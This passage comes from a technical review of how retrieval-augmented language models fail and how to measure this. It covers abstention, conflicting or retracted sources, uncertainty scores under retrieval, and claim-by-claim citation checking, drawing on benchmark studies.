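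When the retrieved passages are insufficient, a system can search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. This suits questions that need two lookups, such as finding which server a project uses and then that server's specifications. However, more passages also give a model more chances to find something that resembles an answer. In the Minecraft test, letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

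Strict instructions can help models abstain when the retrieved passages lack the answer, but they can also make models decline questions they could answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if these were insufficient. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of questions. But Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt restricting models to the passages made them decline many answerable questions. Models trained to abstain had the same problem. One abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models abstained when they had enough information, especially the small Llama 3.1 8B.

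Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would also discard correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly on public question sets without sufficient passages, largely because they had already learned the answers in training. They therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence. On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, using both signals raised the accuracy of those answers by over 5 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. Adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy for Gemma on a harder question set, where the model answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly.

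### Passages that conflict or are wrong

Sufficient passages can still be false. The definition deliberately allows this because a system has no correct answer to check the passages against.

Setiawan tested the danger by editing a passage to support a wrong answer, for example by changing the name of a song's singer. Setiawan then placed the edited passage among four others that lacked the answer. Under the same instruction to abstain, the small models answered 41.6% of these questions. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted answer, and 3% were correct. Telling the models to first consider whether the passages contained enough information made little difference, since the edited passage did appear to answer the question.

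Abstaining when a confident closed-book answer disagreed with the answer given with retrieval cut the rate to 13.3%. This also discarded many correct answers, because a main purpose of retrieval is to correct errors in the model's closed-book answers. Setiawan presents the comparison as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy. It cannot reveal an error that appears in both the passage and the closed-book answer.

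When two retrieved passages disagree, the model may have no basis for choosing. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gave five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second, so swapping the order often reversed their choice. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model 65%. The label made the task easy, but the result shows that it helps to keep each passage's date and status with it.

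Scientific disagreements rarely come with such a label, because a newer trial does not simply replace an older one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Zhang and Wu found in a benchmark that models answer too readily when evidence conflicts. The system can instead report both findings, with the date and design of each study, and let the reader judge.

### What medical experts found

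In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage separately, making 80,502 judgements on answers to 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

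Most of the failure began with the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages supported any of the points a correct answer needed, and together they covered 33% of those points. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The search did worse on exam questions than on patients' questions, perhaps because the long case histories in exam questions contain many details that lead to irrelevant passages.

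The models then chose poorly among the passages they had:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in share of essential points included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

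GPT-4o's fall amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were false. The study is therefore stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm, and both models it tested are old.

Retrieval hurt Llama mainly on essential points that no passage supported. Llama included 51.3% of these points without retrieval and 44.8% with it, which suggests that it left out points it could have stated because the passages did not mention them. On points where it cited a supporting passage, the share it included rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Part of that gain comes from how the points were grouped, since a model that cites a passage for a point will usually state the point.

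Retrieval did not eliminate invented references either. Llama took 38% of its references from memory instead of the passages, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

Kim and colleagues then tried two repairs. They trained a filter on the experts' relevance labels to remove irrelevant passages, and they searched again using the model's first answer as the query, because an answer often contains terms that the question lacks. These are Llama's accuracies with 32 passages on five other question sets:

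| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter and new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The repairs turned a loss into a gain on MedQA. On MedMCQA, they accounted for less than 3 points of the 12-point improvement, because plain retrieval with this many passages already helped. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, and did not improve on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

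These tests measured accuracy on questions that have an answer. In the Minecraft test, adding query rewriting and reranking made all 12 models correctly abstain less often, so developers should also test such repairs on unanswerable questions. Searching with a first answer is also risky because a wrong answer may lead the search to passages that seem to support it.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can pass every test above. It is in the collection, it answers the question clearly, and the model reads it correctly. The problem appears only in the retraction notice, which the journal published later.

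Models' answers rarely reflect such notices. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Working offline, the models classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of their usable answers on other articles.

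Users are unlikely to ask whether an article has been retracted. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier study in which Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to rate 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or serious concern. Giving a chatbot a reference list to screen does not work either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots were unreliable at identifying retracted papers in a list of 132 publications and gave different results when asked again.

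Tools built for literature search have not handled retracted articles more safely than general chatbots. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. They ran the tests between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any article. In topic overviews, Microsoft Copilot presented a retracted article without warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8.

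MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a later test it cited five. Testing a single paper can give a different impression of a tool. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found that ScholarQA flagged one well-publicised retraction, while SciSpace and several other tools summarised the paper without a warning.

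Looking up a paper's status in a database is far more reliable than asking a model. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a sample that Gracia checked. A retraction check can fit into the pipeline as follows:

1. Store each paper's DOI (its permanent identifier) with every passage taken from it.
2. Compare the collection with the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes, when adding papers and regularly afterwards, since a journal may retract a paper years after publishing it.
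3. Label every passage from a retracted paper with the date and reason, and instruct the model not to use it as evidence. If the developer deletes the paper instead, the model may still describe it from memory without a warning.
4. Check the references in the finished answer too, because some may come from the model's memory.

The reason for a retraction matters because not every retraction means the result is false. Among retracted papers that Gracia matched to peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train models, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. The collection included about 12,200 retracted papers and contained no mention of the retraction for 79% of them.

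The retraction check does not catch papers that look sound but rely on retracted ones. In Gracia's OpenAlex sample, 53% of the retracted papers were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. A review that pools data from a retracted trial may carry no warning, so for important medical questions an expert should also check the studies it includes.

### Matching symptoms to remedies

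| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage covers the subject | paper missing from the collection | look up its identifier | add the paper, or abstain |
| The paper is there but a key figure is not | faulty parsing or splitting | search the stored text | change the parser or passage size |
| The right passage ranks too low | weak search or reranker | compare ranks before and after reranking | add synonyms, rewrite the query or change the reranker |
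| The answer is specific but appears in no passage | related but insufficient passages | run a sufficiency check | set a threshold using sufficiency and confidence |
| The model denies that something new exists | outdated collection | compare dates | update the collection and state its date |
| The answer changes with the order of the passages | conflicting passages | swap their order | add dates and status, and report the disagreement |
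| The answer matches its source but is wrong | retracted, outdated or false source | check the retraction database and newer papers | label the source and seek independent evidence |
| The model is right closed-book but wrong with passages | distracting or false passage | remove passages one at a time | filter passages and check the source |
| The model is wrong even with only the right passage | misreading or faulty reasoning | supply the passage by hand | use a stronger model, or a calculator for arithmetic |

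## Measuring uncertainty when answers rest on retrieved passages

When a model copies an answer from a wrong passage, it tends to do so in every sample, so the answers agree and the uncertainty score falls. Suppose a model is asked for a protein's half-life without retrieval. It answers 2 hours in five samples, 6 hours in three and 20 hours in two, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats, and a cautious system would abstain. The system then retrieves a passage about a related protein with a half-life of 9 hours, and all ten new answers are 9 hours. The entropy is now 0, the same as it would be if the passage were correct.

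Retrieval can turn a confabulation, which varies from sample to sample, into a consistent error that comparing samples won't detect. A developer who uses both retrieval and sampling therefore gets less protection than separate tests of each would suggest.

### The part of the uncertainty that sampling misses

Let A be the answer to a question and D the passages that the system might retrieve for it. D can change with the wording of the query, the search settings or the date of the collection. The chain rule of information theory splits the total uncertainty about the answer in two:

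H(A) = H(A | D) + I(A; D)

H(A | D) is the entropy of the answers for a given set of passages, averaged over the sets that the search might return. The mutual information, I(A; D), measures how much the answer depends on which set the search returns. Ten answers sampled from one prompt can be used to estimate the entropy for that prompt's set of passages, which is only one term in the average H(A | D), but not to estimate I(A; D).

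Suppose the system phrases the search query in five ways. Three searches return the passage about the related protein, and every answer sampled from them is 9 hours. The other two return a paper on the right protein, and every answer sampled from them is 2 hours. The entropy within each search is 0, but the pooled answers split 60 to 40, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. All of this entropy is mutual information between the answer and the choice of query, so sampling from only one search would have missed it.

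Varying the search recovers this part of the uncertainty only if the results differ. If all five wordings return the same wrong passage, the total measured uncertainty is still 0. An unreasonable variation, such as a search for the wrong protein, would add disagreement unrelated to the original answer.

Recording which search produced each answer also helps identify the source of uncertainty. If the answers differ between searches but agree within each one, the passages conflict and someone should compare them. If answers vary within a single search, the uncertainty is in how the model uses the passages.

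### How passages change the scores

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures with and without retrieval. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral, and 3,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge datasets. In one condition, they gave the models an irrelevant passage picked at random from the collection.

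Even random passages lowered the average uncertainty. On PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, Mistral's EigV score (roughly the number of distinct meanings among the answers) fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with a random passage. With a correct passage it also fell to 1.08. Semantic entropy fell from 5.66 with no passage to 3.73 with a random one and 3.26 with a correct one, so the random passage produced 80% of the drop. For Llama it produced 29%. (These values exceed 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, because the study used a version of the 2023 formula that does not rescale the probabilities.)

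The drop in semantic entropy came from questions where the random passage changed the answer. On questions where the answer stayed the same, Mistral's entropy barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.02, and Llama's rose. Some of the changed answers may have been harmless, since a model that replies ten times that the passage does not contain the answer would also score as highly certain.

Soudani and colleagues also describe how a good measure should respond to relevant passages. Uncertainty should fall if retrieval corrects an answer or supports one that was already right. It should rise if the model keeps a wrong answer that the passages contradict, or abandons a right one. The table shows the average semantic entropy for Llama on PopQA with one of the search methods.

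| Answer before and after retrieval | Entropy should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | fall | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| Wrong, then right | fall | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| Wrong, unchanged | rise | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Right, then wrong | rise | 4.19 | 3.41 |

Entropy fell in all four cases. When retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, entropy also fell on NQ-Open, from 4.90 to 4.44, but did not change significantly on TriviaQA.

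The score can still rank answers after retrieval, since the wrong answers in the table score higher on average than the right ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy with retrieval was 0.64 on PopQA, 0.67 on NQ-Open and 0.73 on TriviaQA. Reusing a threshold chosen before retrieval was added is the greater danger. A cut-off of 4 chosen closed-book would withhold a typical answer from the last row when it was right, before retrieval, and let it through when it was wrong, after retrieval. Developers should therefore choose the threshold again after adding retrieval or making any major change to the search.

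Newer models respond less uniformly. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3 80B on questions they answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the probability of the answer's tokens for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but for only one on PopQA and none on Natural Questions.

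Misleading passages are the most serious case. Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer 5,008 general-knowledge questions using each of ten retrieved passages separately. They labelled a passage misleading if two language models both judged it misleading. The average entropy of the answer's first token was 1.22 nats with misleading passages and 1.33 with the others. The gap is small, and the other passages include some without an answer, which ought to leave a model unsure.

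Keeping the answer with the lowest entropy still worked better than using the top-ranked passage, raising the average word overlap with the reference answer (F1) from 0.477 to 0.515. But the chosen passage was misleading for 30.3% of questions, slightly more than the 28.9% expected from choosing at random among the ten passages.

Some systems rank passages by information gain, which is the closed-book entropy minus the entropy with the passage. In the half-life example, the wrong passage has a gain of 1.03 nats, the highest possible. Hsu and colleagues point out that the closed-book entropy is the same for every passage, so the passage with the highest gain is also the one with the lowest entropy.

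### Health and science claims in URAG

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes health claims from HealthVer and claims from research papers from SciFact. For each claim, the model chooses one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The benchmark compares the same model on the same claims with and without retrieval. It measures uncertainty by the average size of a conformal prediction set, which is built to contain the right verdict 90% of the time. A set containing all three verdicts rules none of them out.

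The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. HyDE has the model write a hypothetical answer and searches for passages that resemble it. REPLUG runs the model on each passage separately and averages the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages that match the question better.

| Method | HealthVer accuracy | HealthVer set size | SciFact accuracy | SciFact set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 45% | 2.62 | 45% | 2.59 |
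| Plain retrieval | 54% | 2.65 | 70% | 1.94 |
| HyDE | 53% | 2.49 | 72% | 2.00 |
| REPLUG | 51% | 2.24 | 70% | 2.57 |

On SciFact, plain retrieval improved accuracy and reduced uncertainty. On HealthVer, it raised accuracy by 9 points but did not shrink the prediction sets. Confident errors could explain this, because the benchmark recalibrates the sets for each method. If a system assigns almost no probability to the right verdict on more than a tenth of claims, the threshold has to loosen until the sets include nearly every option.

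The SciFact result needs two qualifications. The sets from plain retrieval contained the right verdict only 86% of the time, below the 90% target, although with 187 test claims the shortfall could be due to chance. The search was also easy, since the collection held about one paper per claim, compared with about three for HealthVer.

A second comparison separates the claims that the model judged correctly without retrieval from those it got wrong. On HealthVer, plain retrieval kept 88% of the right verdicts and corrected 27% of the wrong ones. The average set size was 2.59 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, so set size barely distinguished the two groups. On SciFact, retrieval kept 84% of the right verdicts and corrected 58% of the wrong ones, and the average set sizes were 1.75 and 2.08.

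REPLUG is a practical case of the chain rule. Because it averages over passages, its final probabilities reflect both the model's uncertainty given each passage and the disagreement between predictions from different passages. This did not help consistently. Compared with plain retrieval, REPLUG produced smaller sets on HealthVer but much larger ones on SciFact, where the two methods were equally accurate. Averaging can also add noise, since passages irrelevant to a claim still affect the result.

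Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of noise for code and dialogue, but not for the science sets, by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. On DialFact, a set of claims from conversations, the accuracy of plain retrieval fell from 72% to 47%, which was also the accuracy without retrieval.

### Measures built for retrieval

The most direct remedy is to repeat the search as well as the answer. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. Their method, R²C, first records the system's normal run and its answer. It then makes ten altered runs, each with one randomly chosen change:

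- Rephrase one of the search queries.
- Treat the information found so far as unhelpful, and search again on that basis.
- Check the final answer against the documents and the question, and continue searching if it fails.

Confidence is the share of altered runs that end with the original answer. The researchers tested five search systems built on Qwen2.5 7B, with 500 questions from each of three Wikipedia-based sets. These are the average AUROCs for R²C and some of its competitors:

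| Measure | What changes between samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | the whole run | 0.575 |
| Answer consistency, documents kept | only the final reasoning | 0.706 |
| Answer consistency, full rerun | the whole run | 0.743 |
| Answer consistency, rerun from a random step | the later steps | 0.765 |
| P(True) | the whole run | 0.767 |
| R²C | one deliberate change and the steps after it | 0.820 |

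The rows for answer consistency and R²C all count matching answers, so comparing them is the fairest test of the chain-rule account. Keeping the documents gave the lowest score of the four, and R²C gave the highest. R²C also retrieved the most varied documents, with an average of 25 different ones per question, compared with 6 when the documents were kept and about 16 for the two kinds of rerun. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as one system on the hardest question set, for which keeping the documents scored 0.81 and R²C scored 0.76.

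Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi blame semantic entropy's poor score on its reliance on token probabilities, which can be high for an answer copied from a passage. A lack of searching doesn't explain the score, because semantic entropy used the same full reruns as answer consistency, which included new searches. Developers who want an entropy score with retrieval should therefore calculate it from the number of sampled answers that share each meaning, and compare it with plain answer consistency.

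R²C also needed fewer samples. With three altered runs, its AUROC was about 0.77, similar to its closest competitors' with ten, and it generated about 700 tokens instead of 1,700. The answers were short names and facts from Wikipedia, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on scientific literature.

Another approach checks whether the passages support the answer. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi multiply the uncertainty score by

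1.20 − 0.05 × (agreement with the closed-book answer) − 0.05 × (support for the closed-book answer) − 0.90 × (support for the new answer)

Each term in brackets runs from 0 to 1, and a separate fact-checking model estimates the support. If a fully supported new answer replaces an unsupported closed-book answer, its score is multiplied by 0.30. If the two answers disagree and neither has any support, the factor is 1.20. This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-Open, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

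The correction assumes that the passages are true. In the half-life example, the passage supports the wrong answer, so the factor would lower the score if it were not already 0. A support check can catch a model that ignores or misreads its passages, but not one that copies a false passage.

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compare the probability of the same answer with and without the retrieved passages. An answer with a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.02 without them depends almost entirely on the passages. If the probability without them is 0.60, the model would probably have given the answer anyway. A small classifier trained on these probabilities reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on questions about images. Its advantage mostly held when the search method changed, but results were mixed when the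 answering model changed.

Hsu and colleagues instead try to make misleading passages raise uncertainty. They use reinforcement learning to find a short text to insert between the passage and the question. Inserting this text improved results slightly. The lowest-entropy answer came from a misleading passage for 26.0% of questions, down from 30.3%, and the average F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.534.

All methods that resample need more computation with retrieval. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) counts one pass over the passages for the main answer and another for each sample. With ten samples and 5,000 tokens of passages, the model processes 55,000 tokens of passages in total. If the passages stay fixed, the program can process them once and reuse the result, but varying the search loses most of that saving.

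### Searching only when the model is uncertain

Some systems use uncertainty to decide whether to search. Jiang and colleagues introduced an early one, FLARE, in 2023. FLARE drafts the next sentence of an answer, and if any token in the draft has a low probability, it searches for relevant passages and rewrites the sentence.

The main benefit of searching only when a model seems uncertain is fewer searches. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) tested policies that decide when to search based on how much sampled answers vary, using an old GPT-3 model and 75 questions. Always searching gave the best answers but took almost twice as many searches as the two selective policies, whose F1 scores were 0.561 and 0.524.

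Running fewer searches does not always reduce computation. A trigger based on semantic entropy needs ten closed-book answers to decide whether to run one search, which may take more computation than the search itself. Token probabilities and semantic entropy probes require less. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), probes have a correlation of 0.82 with semantic entropy and add less than a millisecond per token. The paper also notes that high entropy does not always mean a search would help. For example, a question with several valid answers can trigger an unnecessary search.

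More seriously, a system that searches only when samples disagree never searches when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a closed-book model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and all ten samples agree on 560 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. The system then runs 320 searches instead of 1,000. Suppose also that it answers correctly 85% of the time when it searches.

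| Policy | Searches | Wrong answers if searching gives 85% accuracy | Wrong answers if searching gives 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 1,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Search when samples disagree | 320 | 168 | 136 |

At 85%, the selective policy runs 68% fewer searches than always searching and makes only 18 more errors. But 120 of its 168 errors are answers on which every sample agreed, and the system shows these to users without a source. Better search widens the gap in errors, because it cannot correct answers to questions for which the system doesn't search. At 95%, the selective policy makes nearly three times as many errors as always searching.

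A developer can measure this loss by running the search anyway on a random subset of the questions where the sampled answers agree. In the example, 100 such questions would include about 18 consistent errors, enough to show that the trigger is unsafe.

Recent systems often let the model decide when to search instead of setting a threshold. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search. In the tests by Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, its answers exactly matched the reference for an average of 33.0% of questions, compared with 21.7% for FLARE, 18.8% for DRAGIN (a 2024 system that also searches as needed) and 17.7% for a single search. Because the reward depends on the final answer, such training could teach a model to search on topics where its confident answers are often wrong, but these scores do not show whether it does.

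### Agents that search over many steps

A research agent may run dozens of searches, each based on earlier results. If it confuses two proteins in the first step, it can be confident in every later step and report accurate facts, but about the wrong protein.

*UProp* (2025) applies a split like the one above to these chains of decisions. Each step's uncertainty has an intrinsic part, which the program can estimate by sampling that step, and an extrinsic part inherited from earlier steps. The extrinsic part is the mutual information between the current decision and the earlier ones. It is harder to estimate because the program has to account for how the run would have continued if those earlier decisions had been different.

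Calibrated confidence scores for single steps are not enough to give a calibrated score for the whole run, which also depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a confidence of 95% and each right 95% of the time. All ten steps are right in 60% of runs if the errors are independent, 95% if the errors always occur together in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one error.

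In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined real runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, so Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints.

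## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A research agent's final report can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and one score for the whole report does not show which claims to doubt.

An overall grade can also miss a dangerous error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one error at a time into medical answers. They had a language model grade the original and altered answers against rubrics, which list points a good answer should contain. The two versions often got the same score, in one case despite a hundredfold error in a dose. In 80% of reviews, clinicians judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

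Semantic entropy has a different problem with whole paragraphs: it can reach its maximum even if every sentence is true. If a model writes ten alternative paragraphs about sotorasib, one may describe the drug's target, another its side effects and a third its trials, and none of these entails the others. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not help, because the new sentence can also change topic. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on biographies, it might describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next.

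### Measuring the uncertainty of each claim

Farquhar and colleagues' solution is to turn each claim back into questions:

1. Split the answer into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, write several questions that it would answer, without giving the answer away.
3. Have the original model answer each question several times, in as few words as possible.
4. Group the new answers and the original claim by meaning, and calculate their entropy.
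5. Average the entropies over all the questions about that claim.

The claim "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" can be checked by asking "Which mutant protein does sotorasib target?" If two new answers are G12C and one is G12D, the split is 3 to 1 counting the original claim, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. A second question, "What kind of molecule does sotorasib target?", would get "a protein" every time and score 0. The average then falls to 0.28 nats because the second question does not test the doubtful part of the claim. Farquhar and colleagues found that poorly aimed questions were the main source of error in their procedure.

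The researchers first tested the method in 2024 on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them as false. They used six questions per claim and three new answers per question. If more than half the answers to a question were refusals, such as "unknown", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

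Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) did slightly better when the system kept less than 80% of the claims. A cautious system would need to operate in that range, since 30% of the claims were false. The test was also small and used biographies, which are simpler than scientific explanations.

The procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, or about 129 for an average biography with seven claims. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) adapts other uncertainty measures to single claims in a similar way, averaging over five questions.

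*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) leaves out the questions. It draws 25 new answers to the original prompt, and an entailment model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The score is the entropy over these three labels. A serious weakness of this score is that it is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim, all 25 contradict it, or none of them mentions the subject. A developer who uses this shortcut should also look at the share of answers that support the claim.

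### Checking each claim against its source

Resampling cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time, so a second check compares each claim with the passage it cites. This involves three questions:

- Does the source exist, and is it the one the answer names?
- Does the passage entail the claim?
- Does the claim keep the passage's conditions, such as the dose, species and population?

A program should compare the title and authors given for each reference with the database record for its identifier, because a working link can lead to the wrong article. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study by Shin and colleagues of 270 cardiology reviews written by three models with web search. Problems affected 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In 77% of the faulty references, the identifier was real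 but belonged to a different article.

Checking whether references are correct is fairly easy to automate. In a sample of 270 references, a procedure based on a language model found 60 of the 62 faulty ones. Its specificity was 98.6%, which implies about three false alarms among the other 208. But a correct reference may still not support the claim it is cited for.

The third question matters because a claim can become false when it loses a condition. "The drug slowed tumour growth in mice at 50 mg/kg" does not entail "The drug slows tumour growth". Farrow and colleagues call this error overgeneralisation. In their example, a model cites a study of severe, treatment-resistant depression as evidence that a drug works for depression in general. A program can extract the dose, species and population from the claim and its source and compare each separately, so the check does not depend on a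 single judgement about entailment.

A claim that fails the source check may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the page cited for a claim was the most common source of support, but that support often came instead from pages cited elsewhere in the answer or from search results that were never cited. Claims with no support from any of these pages were less factual on average. The other retrieved passages are therefore worth checking before deleting a claim.

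### How often citations support their claims

SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cited sources supported the statements in medical answers. According to Peng and Feng's summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), the sources did not always fully support an answer, even when the links were valid and the model used retrieval.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same problem in research agents built on newer models. They had 14 models write reports on a wide range of subjects, then used a language model to judge whether each cited page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. These are the results for six of the models:

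| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When agents could search more, their citations supported the facts less often. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supporting citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but their scoring may explain part of it. They compared each sentence with each of its citations separately. If a sentence combines facts from three papers, each paper may support only a third of it, so all three citations fail. Agents that read more sources probably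 write more such sentences.

Another scoring rule may have lowered the results. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation was not meant to cover.

Other tests give higher figures for some systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from actual use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and rules, so their figures cannot be combined to rank the systems or show a trend over time.

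*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on scientific papers. In the configuration with the highest support rate, sources supported about 58% of the model's cited claims, but the model cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, judging by the references in published papers. A model can therefore have a high support rate and still choose its sources poorly, so developers should measure both.

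### Both checks on one paragraph

Suppose a system writes this paragraph about an imaginary cancer drug, with a citation for each sentence:

"Drug X blocks enzyme A. Its half-life in adults is 9 hours. It shrank tumours in 40% of trial patients. It prolongs survival. Patients with kidney disease should take half the usual dose."

For simplicity, the first check uses one question per claim and three new answers to each question. The model answers closed-book, without the passages in its prompt, because it would otherwise tend to copy them.

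| Claim | New answers | Entropy (nats) | Cited passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks enzyme A | all agree | 0 | says the same | stable and supported; true |
| Half-life is 9 hours | all agree | 0 | says the same, but used a faulty test | stable and supported; false |
| Shrank tumours in 40% | 40%, 25%, 60% | 1.04 | reports 40% | unstable but supported |
| Prolongs survival | all agree | 0 | reports this only in mice | stable but unsupported |
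| Half dose in kidney disease | full dose, quarter dose, avoid | 1.39 | does not mention kidneys | unstable and unsupported |

The system can keep the tumour result. The model could not reliably produce the figure on its own, but the passage supplies it, so the answer now depends on that passage being correct. The system should cite a human trial for the survival claim or add the words "in mice". It should remove the kidney claim or search for a source that supports it.

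The first two claims get identical results, although the half-life is wrong. The faulty measurement may have spread through the literature and into the model's training data, in which case the model's memory and the citation are not independent evidence. A later paper with a better test could reveal the error, but only if the system searches for evidence against a claim that has already passed both checks.

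### Errors in splitting and judging

Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every claim their program extracted from the biographies. Medical advice is harder to split into claims because much of it depends on conditions. "If your kidney function is poor, halve the dose" might become "Your kidney function is poor" and "Halve the dose". The first claim is invented, and the second is wrong for most patients. A fact-checker could reject both, although the original sentence was correct.

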